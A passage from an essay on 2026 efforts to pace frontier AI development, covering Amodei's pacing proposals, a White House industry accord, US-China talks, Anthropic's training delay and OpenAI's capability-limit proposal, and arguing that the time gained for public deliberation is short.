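Anthropic's chief executive proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September (Amodei, 2026). First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the sort of access its employees have, and he committed Anthropic to this. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing didn't mean halting training or technical progress.

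Governments and companies have since agreed to much less than that. On 29 September, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). At a meeting in December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. None of the milestones reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) limits the pace of development.

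The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold further talks. An analyst in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* thought an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The US Treasury secretary said the two presidents also agreed in November that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included this.

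Companies went further on their own. On 30 November, Anthropic said it would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. It also introduced a trial rule of waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called for legislation including speed limits, but described a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". The proposed law would require a 60- to 90-day wait before a much more capable model could help build its successor, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

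On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, under standards that the companies would share. Diario TI noted that the proposal didn't settle who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limits. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies were letting evaluators in but not giving them the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI had promised.

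Time to deliberate has been a minor reason for limiting competition. The July statement asks for time to address emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight, but doesn't mention people working out what they want. One signatory, Edward Hughes, came closer in a personal comment about needing time to understand changes across society. Amodei included "more time for the necessary public deliberations" among the benefits of pacing, but gave much more space to making AI systems safe. OpenAI's essay treats how far AI should surpass people as a question for society, but sets aside no particular time to deliberate about it.

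The periods are also short. Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability, whereas Christiano had imagined people deliberating for ten years or more. Still, a year or two before AIs run people's affairs would be long enough to argue about digital minds in public, write standing instructions and decide which commitments courts should refuse to enforce, and a slower pace afterwards would also help. In the earlier illustration, where new cases doubled every six months, questions filled Alice's waking hours after a year. If the cases doubled every two years instead, that would take four years.
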